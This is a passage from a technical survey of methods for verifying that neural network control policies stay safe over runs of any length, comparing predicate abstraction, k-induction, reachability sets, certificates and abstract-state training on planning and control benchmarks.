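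The other six unfinished instances were all in Blocksworld, and five of them had intervals narrower than 0.3. The main difficulty for these instances was usually the number of paths. Counterexample analysis took more than half the time on six of the 32 instances, and five of those did not finish. Eight instances needed sets of more than 10,000 paths, and six of the eight used applicability filtering. Because so many paths had tiny probabilities, the sets grew this large before their total probability reached p, so the cut-off for improbable paths could not help.

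For future work, Vinzent and colleagues suggest representing the paths more compactly. Han and colleagues had proposed regular expressions, which can describe all the paths round a loop in one short formula. *Structural Abstraction and Refinement for Probabilistic Programs* (2025) addresses programs rather than neural policies and divides the problem differently. Its abstraction deals only with the probabilities and its refinement only with what the program's statements do, so ordinary verification methods can carry out the refinement unchanged.

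### Comparison with probabilistic model checkers

Vinzent and colleagues also ran five established probabilistic model checkers on the problems: Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET. They tried several algorithms, including a refinement method in Storm similar to that of Hermanns and colleagues. Every configuration ran out of time or memory on every instance, except that Storm's explicit engine, which lists the states one by one, solved a six-block problem with 16 neurons per layer in 180 seconds. On this problem, the new method took 79 seconds for an interval at most 0.05 wide, and under 80 seconds with a step size of 0.01.

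None of these tools accepts a neural network as input. Vinzent and colleagues therefore described the network as a second system that runs alongside the first and computes the neurons' values in internal steps before each action. Modest and ePMC can store these values as real numbers. The other three cannot, so their versions of the network use whole numbers of limited precision, and the rounded network may pick different actions from the original.

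This puts the model checkers at a disadvantage because neuron values become part of the state and the internal steps add further states. A program that lists states could avoid this by running the network and keeping only the chosen action, but nobody tested a model checker with such an extension. Storm's one success suggests that it might solve some of the smaller problems with that extension, though the larger ones probably have too many states to list. The workshop version called the new method superior to the model checkers, but the experiment supports only the 2026 version's narrower conclusion that these encodings are ineffective.

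## Other proofs of safety over unlimited time, 2021 to 2026

Tools such as nuXmv and PRISM have no special support for neural networks, so they are weak baselines for the forward search. Several research groups have built verification methods for neural controllers, and some of these also cover runs of any length. Most of the methods come from control engineering, where states are real numbers and the system follows equations of motion.

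### Induction over several steps

Unrolling a system for k steps proves nothing about step k + 1, but k-induction closes this gap with a second check. The first check is that the first k states of every run are safe. The second is that k safe states in a row never lead to an unsafe one, which means that this formula has no solution:

Safe(s₁) ∧ Step(s₁, s₂) ∧ Safe(s₂) ∧ … ∧ Safe(sₖ) ∧ Step(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) ∧ Unsafe(sₖ₊₁)

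The sequence may begin in any state, including one that no run can reach. This makes the formula independent of the length of the run, but it also causes false alarms. Suppose the toy system starts at (5, 2) and the unsafe condition is x ≤ 1. The states (5, 1), (4, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 1) are all safe, but dec leads from the last one to the unsafe state (1, 1). The formula therefore has solutions up to k = 4, although no real run has y = 1. It has none at k = 5, because x cannot start above 5, but that formula contains five copies of the network. Adding the condition y ≥ 2, which every step preserves, makes k = 1 enough. The refinement loop of 2023 found the same condition, in the form of the predicate y > 1.

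*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) combines k-induction with the solver Marabou in a tool called whiRL 2.0. Its main example is Aurora, a neural network with 48 hidden neurons that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora's 30 inputs are three statistics for each of its last ten decisions. Nine of the ten sets of statistics carry over from one decision to the next, and the formula enforces this overlap. The newest set can take any values that fit the internet conditions being considered, so the proof needs no exact model of the internet.

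The two Aurora properties state that something good eventually happens. To prove this, the tool shows that no k consecutive states can all lack the good event. With k = 2, the tool proved in a few seconds that Aurora eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent. Proving that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor required k = 5 and about 4.5 hours. However, *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) reports that the whiRL papers encoded an Aurora property incorrectly, and that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake. The proofs hold for the formulas the solver received, which may differ from the intended properties.

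whiRL 2.0 also searches for invariants, with help from the user. For Aurora, it used a binary search to bound how far the network can lower its rate when conditions are excellent, which it should not do at all. Amir and colleagues call this bound an invariant, but it describes a single decision. It is therefore easier to find than a condition like y ≥ 2, which has to survive every step.

If the formula for the second check has a solution, the user learns only that either k was too small or the property is false. The tool therefore alternates this check with bounded model checking, which can find a real violation.

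### Sets that enclose every run

Reachability analysis begins with the set of start states and repeatedly computes a set that contains all successors of the states in the previous set. The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so tools enclose them in simpler shapes. Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the shape used.

Let the toy system start at x = 5 with any y from 0 to 5, where both variables are real numbers and the unsafe condition is again x ≤ y − 1. After one step, x is 4 or 5, depending on y. The smallest box around the new states has x between 4 and 5 and y between 0 and 5. It contains the unsafe state (4, 5) because a box cannot represent how x and y are related. A polyhedron can, by bounding x − y. The network picks dec only when x − y > 0.5, so x − y stays above −0.5 after the step, while wait leaves it unchanged. The set with x − y ≥ −0.5 therefore contains all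 successors of its own states. It contains no unsafe state, so the system is safe for runs of any length.

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker used this principle in 2021. They fixed the directions of the polyhedron's faces in advance and found each face's position by solving an optimisation problem. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes their work as the first technique to verify that a neural policy keeps a system safe for unlimited time. However, Sun and colleagues' robot method had already done this for a more specialised system in 2018.

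Most current tools of this kind cover only a fixed period. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), four tools analysed 12 benchmarks, including cars, aircraft and pendulums. The longest lasts 40 seconds, and the controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The tools use shapes including polytopes, intervals and polynomials with an error bound.

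One benchmark is a quadrotor with 12 state variables, which has to reach a certain altitude and stay there within a five-second period. The tool CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which builds on the solver α,β-CROWN, had to divide the start region into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the start region was a hundredth as wide in each direction.

How a controller is trained can matter as much as the choice of tool. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the usual way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify a network of the same size trained on whole sets of states.

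These tools are less suited to systems like the planning benchmarks. One of the 12 problems is a collision-avoidance system with discrete time steps, where the pilot can respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations. CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in support for this problem, so their developers wrote special algorithms for it. The three tools that attempted it fixed the pilot's choice in advance, for example to the middle acceleration, so their proofs do not cover every combination of choices. The forward search handles such choices by giving each one its own operator.

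If an enclosing set touches the unsafe region, the real system may still be safe. The tools therefore also simulate individual runs and report a violation only if one of them is unsafe. Otherwise the result is "unknown". In the spacecraft benchmark, simulations suggested that the controller was safe, but CORA could not prove this because its sets grew too quickly.

### Functions that certify safety

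A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state in a way that proves runs avoid the unsafe states. For the original toy system, B(x, y) = x − y is a certificate. It is at least 0 in every start state and negative in every unsafe state, and no step under the policy changes it from nonnegative to negative. The condition B(x, y) ≥ 0 is equivalent to the invariant x ≥ y.

Certificates become more useful when outcomes are random. Suppose B meets these conditions:

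- B is never negative
- B is at most ε in every start state
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state
- from any state that is not unsafe, the expected value of B after one step is no larger than its current value

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most ε. If each run stops at its first unsafe state, and a fraction q of the runs stop this way, the average of B is at least q. That average started at no more than ε and cannot have risen, so q is at most ε.

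In the toy system where dec slips with probability 0.1, B can be 0.1 where x ≥ y + 1, 0 where x = y, and 1 where x < y. From x = y + 1, the expected value of B after dec is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so it does not rise. From x = y + 2 it falls to 0.09, and from farther away it stays at 0.1. Since B is at most 0.1 in every start state, the risk is at most 0.1, the same bound as in the probabilistic forward search. The worst-case probabilities computed by that search for its abstract states always form such a certificate.

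In control problems, the certificate is often a neural network too. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues trained such networks to prove that a system reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states with at least a given probability, over unlimited time. This is a stronger property than the one Vinzent and Hoffmann verified in 2024, which a policy can satisfy without ever reaching the goal. The method can train a policy together with its certificate, search for a certificate for an existing policy, or adjust a policy that fails. Žikelić and colleagues tested it on three non-linear control tasks.

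The method requires the system to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the state changes the next state by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This lets a checker test a grid of points and extend the result to the states between them. A guard that switches an operator on or off can violate this requirement, because two neighbouring states may have very different successors.

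A policy may be safe even if training finds no certificate. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) partly addresses this with a second type of certificate, which puts an upper limit on the probability of staying safe. A low limit shows that the policy is dangerous. Both types still require verifying a neural certificate over the whole relevant state space. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates move the work of verification to the certificate without removing it.

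### Training the policy on abstract states

Transition tests take a lot of computation because a network can pick different actions within one abstract state. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, avoid this problem by changing the policy. They divide the state space into small boxes and give the network the borders of the current box instead of the exact state. The network then picks the same action throughout a box, so one evaluation replaces all solver queries about its decisions there. The verifier finds the possible next boxes by computing how far that action can move the states in the box.

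Suppose each box for the toy system contains one value of x and two values of y. The original network picks dec at (3, 2) and wait at (3, 3), but these states share a box, so a policy trained on boxes has to choose one action for both. Picking dec would lead from (3, 3) to the unsafe state (2, 3). A safe policy therefore waits in this box, even though dec would be harmless from (3, 2). Larger boxes make verification faster but can make the policy worse at its task.

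Verification time depends much more on the number of boxes than on the size of the network, which hardly matters. Jin and colleagues took two seconds to prove that a pendulum balanced by a network with layers of 400 and 300 neurons never tilts more than 90 degrees. The proof needed only about 1,100 boxes because the start region was tiny. For a car that has to climb a hill, the verifier explored 1.3 million boxes in 19 minutes. It reached its limit of 10 million boxes after about four hours on a pole-balancing task and about six hours on a platoon of four cars, so neither result is a full proof.

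Trainify, a tool from 2022, removes the need to choose the size of the boxes by hand. In a loop similar to CEGAR, it starts with large boxes, verifies the policy during training, splits the boxes where a property fails and continues training. It does not check whether a failure is real, so it may split boxes unnecessarily. The resulting policies satisfied every property tested on six control tasks. But this approach cannot verify a network already trained on exact states.

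Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, whose first author is not the Katz of Reluplex, also use boxes but leave the network unchanged. A solver lists the actions that the network can pick in each box, and the method splits boxes with more than one action until they reach a minimum size. If A(c) is the set of actions for box c, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Cᵢ(c, a) is the set of boxes that outcome i of action a can reach, the bound on the risk is

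P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ(c, a) of P(c′)

with P(c) = 1 for every box that overlaps the unsafe region. The formula sets no limit on the number of steps.

This method needs far fewer network queries than testing every transition, but it treats the choice of action and that action's effect separately. In the toy system, it would therefore allow the unsafe dec transition from x ≥ y to x < y, which the transition test of Vinzent and colleagues rules out.

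### Intervals of probabilities

Some policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. These probabilities usually vary within an abstract state, so *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) labels each abstract transition with an interval that contains every probability that transition can have.

The network gives each action a score, and the probability of an action is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each action's score. This probability is highest when the action's own score is at its upper bound and the other scores are at their lower bounds. If one action scores between 0 and 1 and the only other action scores 0, the first action's probability lies between 0.5 and about 0.73. The method splits abstract states until no interval is wider than a chosen limit. It then computes the highest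 probability of failure that the intervals allow.

The table shows some results for networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. "Merging" means that the tool reuses an earlier, larger abstract state instead of adding a new one inside it, which saves time but can loosen the bound:

| Problem | Steps | Shape of abstract states | Widest interval | Merging | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
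| Bouncing ball, large start region | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball, large start region | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | no | 0.057 | 69 min |

For the bouncing ball, changing the shape lowered the bound from 0.63 to 0, so a high bound may be due more to the abstraction than to the policy. Unlike the probabilistic forward search, the method gives no lower bound to distinguish the two cases.

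The step counts in the table were typically the largest that Bacci and Parker could check in three hours. None of these bounds applies to later steps. The 2024 paper on stochastic policies avoids a step limit by querying the policy and building the resulting chain of states, which works only if there are few enough reachable states to list.

### How the methods compare

The table summarises what each method covers. For predicate abstraction, it describes the work on neural policies.

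| Method | States and actions | Uncertainty covered | Length of run | Knowledge of the system | If the proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate abstraction | whole numbers, a list of actions | several possible outcomes, with or without probabilities | unlimited | linear guards and updates | a real unsafe run, or no answer in time |
| k-induction in whiRL 2.0 | real numbers, continuous or listed actions | any reaction the formula allows | unlimited | limits on how observations can change | a real run from a start state, or a need for larger k |
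| Enclosing sets | real numbers, mostly continuous actions | bounded disturbances | usually a fixed period | equations of motion | an unsafe simulated run, or "unknown" |
| Learned certificates | real numbers | random disturbances | unlimited | a Lipschitz continuous model | no certificate, which leaves safety open |
| Training on abstract states | real numbers, continuous or listed actions | bounded disturbances | unlimited, if the search finishes | equations of motion | a path that may be spurious |
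| Probability intervals | real numbers, a list of actions | random choices by the policy | 6 to 20 steps in the tests | equations of motion | a high bound that may be loose |

Few of these methods need a perfect model. As with the Turtlebot, the model may allow behaviour that the real system cannot produce, but it must include everything the real system can do. Marzari and colleagues list the gap between models and changing real environments as an open problem in the field.

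Nearly all this work uses small networks. Vinzent and colleagues verified policies with up to 128 hidden neurons, and the enclosing-set tools handle somewhat larger ones. Training on abstract states allows bigger networks only because the verifier does not have to analyse what happens inside them.

No common benchmark allows the tools to be ranked, and benchmarks with similar names can be different problems. JuliaReach verified a cruise controller for five seconds, or 50 decisions, in half a second, while Bacci and Parker needed at least 29 minutes for seven steps. But their cars start much closer together. Their policy also chooses actions at random, so their tool has to bound a probability instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Sasaki and colleagues say their competition is not meant to rank tools, even on shared problems. The planning benchmarks for predicate abstraction have whole-number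 variables and guards, which most of the control tools do not support.

In a July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues list the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification as an open challenge. Only three entries in their table of methods cover more than one step, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. They do not discuss predicate abstraction. For long-term safety, they recommend multi-step methods or certificates, depending on which assumptions fit the system. By that standard, predicate abstraction suits systems with whole-number variables, explicit rules and a short list of actions, while certificates and enclosing sets suit physical systems with smooth motion.
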